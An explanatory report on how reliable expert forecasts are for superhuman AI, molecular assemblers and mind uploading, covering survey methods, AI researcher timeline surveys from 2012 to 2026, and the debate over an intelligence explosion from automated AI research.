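# What scientists expect of superhuman AI, molecular assemblers and mind uploading within a century, and how reliable those expectations are

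## What is being forecast, and what counts as evidence?

Some scientists and engineers expect three technologies to become possible within about a hundred years: artificial intelligence far more capable than people, machines that build objects molecule by molecule, and computers that run a human mind. Researchers have argued over all three since at least the 1980s. Some expect all of them by the middle of this century, some think they will take centuries, and some think at least one will never work. There is far better evidence about AI than about the other two, both on how many scientists hold each view and on how reliable their forecasts are.

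### The three technologies

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, means AI vastly better than people across all or nearly all fields. IBM's Watson computer, which beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy* in 2011, did not qualify because it was useless at almost everything else. Most surveys of AI researchers use a lower threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine could meet that definition by being only slightly better than a good worker at everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and its exact meaning varies by author.

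A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that holds reactive molecules in exact positions, so that they bond into a product with every atom where the designer wanted it. Nobody has built one. K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In his description, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, the machine is a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape that directs the arm. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material, and the arm moves each piece into place on the unfinished object, where a chemical reaction fixes it. Drexler expected such machines to work fast, since a fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second.

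The word "nanotechnology" covers much more than molecular assemblers, so a thriving nanotechnology industry is not evidence about assemblers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, points out that carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology, but none of them provides a programmable way to manufacture large objects. The later and broader name for that ability is atomically precise manufacturing.

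Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a computer model of it that behaves as the original would. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a version imagined by the roboticist Hans Moravec. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon whose hand branches into billions of microscopic fingers exposes some brain cells and monitors their electrical and chemical activity until its computer can simulate them. It then removes those cells and repeats the process on deeper layers until the skull is empty and only the simulation is left. The definition leaves open the philosophical question of whether the simulation would be the same person.

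### Why people discuss them together

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, estimated how much computing a brain does. The retina sends signals down about a million nerve fibres, ten times a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such signal, which comes to a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by a compromise factor of 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions a second. Computing had been getting 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. He thought people should join the machines once the machines had surpassed them, which makes uploading a response to superhuman AI.

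The inventor Ray Kurzweil covers all three technologies in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The critical blog post *Coming soon (or not)* explains the singularity as a hypothetical moment when accelerating technology produces an AI that keeps improving itself, with consequences nobody can foresee. Kurzweil's chapter on reverse-engineering the brain includes a passage on scanning it with nanobots, or microscopic robots, and ends with uploading. The next chapter covers assemblers and AI. In his account, each technology helps produce the others. Kurzweil also thanks Moravec for reviewing the book's scientific content and Drexler for ideas used in its dialogues, so agreement among these writers does not amount to several independent opinions.

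Some people who attend conferences on the subject make the same links. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants at an Oxford meeting for any milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away. One person's list included uploading a mammal and confidently expecting Drexler's nanotechnology within two years.

The chance that all three technologies will be possible by a given date cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. Someone who gives superhuman AI 80%, uploading 30% and assemblers 20% can give the bundle 20% at most, and only about 5% if the three are independent. They probably aren't independent, since a superhuman AI might do the research that the other two need, and that moves the figure from 5% towards 20%.

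### Four claims that sound alike

"Possible within a century" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the laws of physics allow the technology. A stronger claim is that engineers could build it, given time and money, and a still stronger one is that they will probably be able to by a certain date. The last is that someone will build it and people will use it, which depends on prices, laws and tastes as much as on science.

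The physicist Richard Feynman kept mostly to physics in a 1959 talk that Drexler reprints. He asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked, and ruled out only chemically unstable arrangements. He also sketched a method in which quarter-scale mechanical hands would build hands a quarter of their own size, and so on, with the builders improving the precision of their tools at every stage. He called this "a very long and very difficult program", and the nearest he came to a date for arranging atoms at will was "in the great future". According to notes on Drexler's work published by Open Philanthropy (2015), his book *Engines of Creation* also began as an argument about limits, meant to estimate the boundary between what will probably be possible and what won't.

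Forecasters have to distinguish between when a technology becomes feasible and when people adopt it. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked them when various occupations would become "fully automatable" and added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." It also told them to ignore any part of a job where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. A respondent could therefore consistently expect machines to be able to do all of a surgeon's work by 2050 and human surgeons to still be operating in 2080.

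*The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to Kurzweil, shows how much these claims can differ. Aaronson granted that within a century people may have built molecular nanobots and superintelligent AIs and uploaded their brains, though he thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He wrote that the whole vision was compatible with all known laws of physics and might even come to pass if humans survived long enough. But he was not at all convinced that the singularity was near, by which he meant "before 2045, or even 2300", and if forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away.

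His reasons had more to do with ignorance than with any particular obstacle. In theoretical computer science, a researcher can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how far off the answer is, so he thought it made sense to ask which easier question has to be answered first. He also suspected that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. When he tried AI research himself, he found plenty of exciting progress, but he thought a field could progress without being on course to finish within a lifetime.

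Aaronson objected to one part of the vision itself, the idea that AI could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though the simulation may run faster or slower. By analogy, he expected that humans could still understand a superhuman mind, if only in extreme slow motion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that Aaronson had mistaken not knowing how to build AI for knowing that it was far away. Yudkowsky wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years away, and still looked that way when it was five years away. Yudkowsky was right on this point, and Aaronson later conceded in *On being wrong about AI* that he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted none. In his defence,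 he noted that Yudkowsky had also failed to foresee that the change would come simply from scaling up neural networks. Aaronson had to retract the date, but not his view of the physics.

### Kinds of evidence

The best way to find out how widely scientists hold an expectation is to survey a defined population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year. The organisers know whom they asked, so they can count how many didn't respond. The next best is a poll at a conference, where the organisers know who was present but the participants chose to attend. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at their meeting, described the participants as "an already self-selected group", and advised readers to treat the results with great caution.

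An expert panel's report ranks lower on this question. Its members may well have studied the arguments more closely than survey respondents do, but somebody chose them, and they sign a single text, which can hide their initial disagreements. A statement by one scientist shows only that at least one informed person holds the view, and that person may later reconsider, as Aaronson did. A report that "some" scientists predict something is vaguer still, because it doesn't indicate how many. For example, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, introduced all three technologies by saying that "some reputable computer scientists" expected them within several decades.

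The ranking of evidence depends on the question. On whether assemblers would break the rules of chemistry, for example, one panel that has checked the calculations is better evidence than any number of questionnaires.

### How to read a survey result

Suppose an organiser writes to twelve scientists to ask how likely some machine is to be feasible within 25, 50 and 100 years, and five reply.

| | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
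|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Ben | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Chloe | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Dev | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Eva | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average of the five | 25% | 45% | 64% |

Each person's row is a probability curve. It can rise or stay flat at later dates but cannot fall, because a machine that is feasible within 25 years is also feasible within 50. Ana and Ben reach 50% before fifty years, Chloe at fifty, and Dev at a hundred, while Eva does not reach it within the century. Chloe is third of the five, so the median forecast is fifty years. The median would be the same if Eva answered "never", but an average date cannot be calculated when one of the answers is "never".

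The bottom row is an aggregate forecast, a single curve that averages everyone's probabilities at each date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives its main result in this form. In the example, the aggregate reaches 45% after fifty years. If a straight line joins the last two points, it passes 50% after about 63 years, thirteen years later than the other answer from the same five people.

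The response rate is five out of twelve, or 42%. If the seven who didn't respond all agree with Eva, the median of the whole group is more than a hundred years. If they all agree with Ana, it is under twenty-five years. The low response rate leaves room for an error that large, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

Sandberg and Bostrom's survey had almost exactly this rate, about 41%. Participants' median dates for human-level machine intelligence were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Individual estimates for the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two participants thought human-level machine intelligence would never happen.

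### How uneven the evidence is

The large surveys are all about AI. The most important is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run more than once among authors at leading AI conferences. Whole brain emulation has one recent survey of neuroscientists. Molecular assemblers have no comparable survey, only a long dispute among individual scientists and a few panel reports.

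Surveys that touch on molecular assemblers tend to ask about something else. In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and the Institute for the Future polled Fellows of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The Fellows did not expect nanotechnology to have a significant commercial impact within 20 years, according to Newswise, in *Bursting Tech Bubbles Before They Balloon*. That forecast concerns sales, and nanotechnology in general rather than assemblers. *Futuristic Physicists?*, a physicist's survey of faculty and students at leading American universities, came a little closer with a question about making food by patterning atoms and molecules. The median professor thought this unlikely ever to happen, but expected robots that converse intelligently and do the housework within 500 years. A reader complained that the questions mixed what physics forbids with what nobody would pay for.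 The author agreed, and said he had wanted to measure the combined effect. None of his twenty questions concerned mind uploading.

No survey appears to have asked the same scientists about all three technologies, defined roughly as above. The closest is a survey that William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation reported in 2005. He asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" when they expected each of a long list of applications. They came from government, universities and companies, and few of them worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. Their median date for having the computing power and knowledge to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085. Their median was 2050 both for molecular machines that solve a wide range of problems on a global scale and for a complete map of the connections in the human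 brain. These milestones fall short of the three technologies, because a machine equal to a brain would not be superhuman, a molecular machine need not be an assembler, and a map of connections is not a running mind. The group expected useful molecular machines 35 years before human-level AI, but so far AI has advanced faster.

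## When do AI researchers expect machines to match people at every task?

In surveys, AI researchers have given earlier dates than 2085, the year Bainbridge's contributors chose for a machine equal to the human brain. In the main surveys since 2012, the date given for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2061. But the organisers did not all ask about the same kind of machine, and respondents to each survey disagreed by decades and sometimes by centuries.

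### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) compared four groups of experts. They sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid terms that belonged to one camp, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence". They defined it as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. This is an easier test than the HLMI of later surveys, which covers every task and adds a condition on cost. Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that "most professions" was ambiguous, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

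Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such a machine, choosing any year up to 5000 or ticking "never". These are the median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
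| Two conferences on AGI, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The four 50% dates lie within ten years of each other, even though these groups had little in common. The people at the philosophy conference were mostly theorists, and many doubted that AI would progress easily. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, gave a keynote there. The people at the AGI conferences mostly did technical work and believed the field should return to building general AI. The Greek association admits only published researchers.

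The overall median of 2040 is a poor summary of the replies, because 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conferences, where the median was also 2040. No other group had a median earlier than 2048. For the view of leading researchers at the time, 2050 is the better figure, although it comes from only 29 people.

The groups disagreed more about how machines would reach human level than about when. Müller and Bostrom asked which lines of research might contribute most, and let people pick several. In the AGI group, 46% included whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did.

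Individuals disagreed much more than the medians suggest. The average 50% date was 2081, forty-one years later than the median, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 153 years. Respondents could choose years from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the average but not the median. The averages exclude people who ticked "never", as seven did for a 50% chance and 28, about one in six, did for a 90% chance.

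Two slightly older polls had given very different results. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, and 123 people there voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and fifty chose "never", according to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave machines an even chance of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. The wording probably explains some of the gap, because "every other aspect of human intelligence" can include understanding and perhaps feeling, which a list of professions can't. But the AGI conference had also attracted people who thought general AI was worth working on now.

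### Surveys of published authors

For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts writes to researchers who have recently published papers. It received 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022, both times from people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which added three more conferences and a journal and received 2,778 replies.

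Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains its design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the organisers wrote to around 20,000 researchers, every author from the six venues whose contact details they could find. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply, and they paid respondents. Beforehand, they had volunteers talk aloud while answering, to learn how people understood each question. They have kept the wording almost identical since 2016, so changes in the answers are unlikely to come from changes in the questions. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to a random share of respondents. The 2023 HLMI forecast comes from 1,714 people.

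The headline date is the year at which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. Each person supplies only three points, such as a 10% chance in ten years, 50% in thirty and 90% in eighty, so before averaging the analysts fit a smooth curve to those points. They use a family called gamma distributions, which start at zero and can have a long tail into the future. Both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

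The table shows the results and those of a similar survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. The last column gives the number of years from the survey to the 50% date.

| Survey | People who took part | 10% chance | 50% chance | Years to the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | – | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
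| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |

From 2016 to 2022 the 50% date hardly moved, so the expected wait shrank about as fast as time passed. This doesn't fit the old complaint, which Müller and Bostrom repeat, that forecasters always put human-level AI about 25 years away. The expected wait in the 2016 survey was much longer than that, and a constant 25-year wait would have moved the date from 2041 in that survey to 2047 in the 2022 one. The 10% date did slip, from 2025 to 2029, so the conference authors surveyed in 2022 thought a very early arrival less likely than those surveyed in 2016 had.

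Zhang and colleagues approached 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. They also went back to people who had answered in 2016, and found that this group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Over three years, the group's expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. The steady dates in the table therefore don't show that individual researchers kept the same view, since each survey reached a largely new set of people in a fast-growing field. The size of the shift is uncertain because fewer people answered twice than answered either survey. The move toward later dates is still interesting, because the opposite happened four years later.

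### The thirteen-year drop

AI Impacts closed one survey of AI researchers on 3 August 2022 and opened the next fourteen months later, on 5 October 2023. Between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Many researchers and public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and others signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues mention most of these events as background to the survey, but don't show which ones changed people's minds.

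The shift to earlier dates probably didn't come from surveying more optimistic researchers. The 2023 survey covered six venues and the previous one only two, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, a statistical test gave about a one in ten thousand chance of seeing so large a difference if nothing had changed. The expected date for the full automation of labour, though much later, also became 48 years earlier.

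Thirteen years sounds like a revolution in opinion, but it looks smaller when expressed as a probability. The 2022 curve passed 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. If a straight line joins those two points, the researchers of 2022 gave HLMI about a 33% chance by 2047:

10% + 40% × (18 ÷ 31) ≈ 33%

A year later they gave it 50%. That increase of roughly seventeen percentage points is substantial, but not a complete change of mind. It moved the 50% date so far because the 2022 curve rises slowly in the middle of the century, by little more than one point a year. The 10% date, which was already near, moved by only two years.

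Researchers' expectations for the near future also changed less. On the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of the tasks they moved later. ChatGPT may have made a general machine seem like a more natural extension of existing work, even to people whose forecasts for particular tasks barely changed. Or people may hold beliefs about 2050 so loosely that a year of headlines can shift them. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the technical progress and the publicity reached respondents at the same time.

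### Disagreement behind the dates

AI Impacts reconstructed each person's probability curve from the 2022 answers and drew the curves on one chart, which they almost fill. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, somebody more or less endorses almost every combination of date and probability. AI Impacts reports that individuals again "disagreed a lot" in 2023.

In the published charts, the band around the 2023 average is narrower than the one around the 2022 average. Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample and doesn't mean that researchers' views converged. The bands are confidence intervals, which show how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of this population. Adding respondents makes that measurement more precise whether or not they agree.

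They also point out that, with so much disagreement, most individual AI researchers must be poor guides to the date, however good they are at AI. If one expects HLMI in 2035 and another in 2150, at most one of them can be close. The average might still be accurate, since people's errors can cancel out, as they do when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. That works best when the errors are independent, which they may not be among researchers who read the same papers and see the same demonstrations.

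Explicit models don't narrow the range. Grace and colleagues list median dates from several methods of predicting advanced AI, taken from a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues. One method starts from the amount of computation that biological brains and evolution have used, and gives 2052. Another, based on whole brain emulation, gives 2064. A third treats AI development as a process of accumulating insights and gives a date after 3000. Some of these dates are for AGI and others for AI that transforms the economy, which could happen without full generality, but this difference explains little of the gap of nearly a thousand years.

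### What has come out since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The results would be the obvious way to check whether the thirteen-year drop was the start of a trend, but they don't appear to have been published. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for newer figures, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". An FAQ that Grace (2025) posted on 31 October still listed them as "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still used the 2023 survey for researchers' HLMI dates.

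Those dates are now more than three years old, and there is some reason to think a new survey would produce earlier ones. The median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. But Metaculus users are not a sample of AI researchers, and their 2023 date was already eight years earlier than the conference authors' date.

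People involved in AI safety also tend to give early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI calls such views fairly common within the AI safety community. They are much less common among published AI authors, so anyone who quotes "the experts" should say which group they mean.

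The best-known survey evidence on the sceptical side is a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, as Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The question was about whether a particular method would work, not when AGI would arrive. The result therefore doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far off, though people often cite it as evidence of this. Someone who expected a new method to succeed by 2030 could have given the majority's answer, as could someone who thought AGI would take two centuries.

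This opinion is also specific to its time, because "current approaches" can only have meant the methods respondents knew by early 2025, when models trained to reason at length before answering had been publicly available for about six months. Since then, developers have changed their training methods a good deal, as well as using more computing power. If one of them builds something that everyone accepts as AGI, researchers will probably disagree about whether scaling produced it.

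Two large surveys from 2026 focused on researchers' attitudes to AI rather than on when they expect it to match people. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and they believe theirs is the largest survey of its kind. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which they could do whether they expected human-level machines in five years or fifty.

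### The 2026 expert panel

The newest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, returning to the same people with new sets of questions. The Institute chose experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and policy specialists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel is therefore hand-picked, and it is a broader group than the conference authors. The Institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

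The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with how people performed in 2025. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces and still qualify.

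The Institute then split the forecast in two. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. It also asked when this would happen if it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by the 80%:

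| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

The products are only approximate, because the expert in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

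| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Goran | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Hana | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

The medians of the first two columns are the same as LEAP's, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the three people's overall chances is 28.5%, because Goran is in the middle on the first question and Hana on the second. If the people who were surest about AGI had also expected it soonest, the same person would have been in the middle on both questions, and multiplying the medians would have given the exact median of the overall chances. Real panellists who are surer about AGI probably do tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. An exact figure would require each person's answers to both questions.

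The question also concerns what panellists will agree on, which differs slightly from what machines will be able to do. Experts might take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or an impressive system might convince them too early. The Institute has had trouble with this format before. In *Introducing LEAP* it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misrepresented the answers, because panellists had been forecasting which scenario the panel would later choose, and the Institute corrected its wording.

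The overall chance given by LEAP's experts reaches 50% about a decade later than the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of conference authors. This is surprising because LEAP's definition is easier to satisfy in most respects, and its experts had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. HLMI has to do every task, including plumbing and surgery, and do it more cheaply than people, while LEAP's AGI can ignore physical work, fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's definition is clearly more demanding only in comparing AI with the best tenth of professionals.

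Part of the difference may come from the panel's economists and policy specialists, who might expect slower progress than people who build AI. They can't explain all of it, because the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave nearly the same dates. The extra requirement that most panellists agree may also contribute. The calculations differ too, since AI Impacts averaged whole curves and the Institute reported median answers.

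## Do experts expect AI to go far beyond human ability?

A machine could count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) while being only slightly better than human workers, so some surveys also included questions about what would happen after HLMI. The typical respondent thought machines would probably become vastly better than people within thirty years of reaching HLMI, but probably not within two. Far fewer people answered these questions than gave dates for HLMI, and the wording was more open to interpretation.

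### Two years or thirty

The 2023 ESPAI included three questions about rapid progress, each put to a different group of about 300 people, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One group of 282 had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years and within thirty.

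Müller and Bostrom had put a similar question to their four groups a decade earlier, about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. These are the median answers:

| Who answered | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
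| All four groups | 10% | 75% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 10% | 60% |

Müller and Bostrom report in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This describes the AGI conference participants, who gave the most replies, much better than the most-cited authors, who thought superintelligence that soon was as likely as not. The most-cited authors' answers are close to those conference authors gave in 2016, even though Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar for HLMI, which left machines further to go to reach superintelligence.

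Between 2016 and 2023, the ESPAI date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the 30-year figure rose from 50% to 60% over the same period, while the medians for the other rapid-progress questions did not change. Researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about when machines will match people than about what will happen afterwards.

The ESPAI question explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more skilled than a good surgeon would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. Some of the 60% may therefore come from people who expect very cheap machines but not superhuman ones. The effect may be modest, because the most-cited authors still gave 50% when answering Müller and Bostrom's question, which did not mention cost.

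Another 298 people estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. These are higher than the estimates for vastly better machines, which seems odd but could make sense. A huge number of machines merely as good as human researchers might be enough to speed up technology, whereas the other question required machines to be vastly better in "all professions", so falling short in one would be enough to rule it out.

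### From a waiting time to a date

None of these answers gives the chance of superhuman AI by a particular year. A rough figure comes from multiplying the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 by the 60% chance that vastly better machines follow within thirty years:

0.5 × 0.6 = 30% by 2077

This figure is a minimum, because it leaves out cases where HLMI arrives after 2047 and machines still become vastly better than people by 2077. If the chance of HLMI rises to 80% by 2110, the same multiplication gives 48% by 2140. The calculation for 2126, a century from now, uses the chance that HLMI arrives by 2096. On a straight line from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, that chance is about 73%, and 60% of 73% is 44%.

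The multiplication assumes that the 60% holds whenever HLMI arrives. But respondents had to assume only that HLMI would exist "at some point", so the 60% is an average over early and late arrivals. If HLMI were certain to arrive eventually, with a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, the average would be 60% if superhuman AI had a 100% chance of following an early arrival within thirty years and a 20% chance of following a late one within thirty years. The chance of superhuman AI by 2077 would then be at least 50%. If the 100% and 20% were swapped, it would be at least 10%.

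The first case seems closer to the truth. If HLMI comes early, it will probably be because AI research turned out to be easier than expected, and it might well stay easy. But HLMI might also come early because companies spent enormous sums on computing power, and they could run out of money or electricity soon afterwards. The 30% also depends on the HLMI question's assumption that science continues without major disruption.

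### The feedback argument

Many people who expect rapid progress once AI reaches human level rely on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

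Good started from a machine that was already superhuman, so his argument can't explain how machines would get that far. Newer versions start from AI that does AI research about as well as people do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that get better at research in effect give their developer a larger and faster research staff, and that staff then builds better AI systems.

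The staff could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

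Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Economists express the balance between a growing workforce and this growing difficulty as a number, *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three the margin of error extends below 1.

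Chan and colleagues average these estimates to calculate how much progress would speed up after AI had taken over all AI research. At present, better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The next doubling would take 76% as long, or 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6 months, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. The value of *r* may also be too high, because the estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly and may count some of the gains from hardware as gains from software.

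In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers about a short version of the argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Fewer than a quarter gave it a chance of 20% or less. The median is usually reported as "about even", which covers chances from 41% to 60%, but it falls near the bottom of that range, at about 43% if the answers within it are evenly spread.

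### Reasons to expect slower progress

AI researchers' views on the feedback loop differ partly by where they work. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but sixteen mentioned technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Some interviewees thought academics avoided the subject for fear of looking like cranks, and others thought companies had an incentive to exaggerate. The sample was not random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts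 and recommendations.

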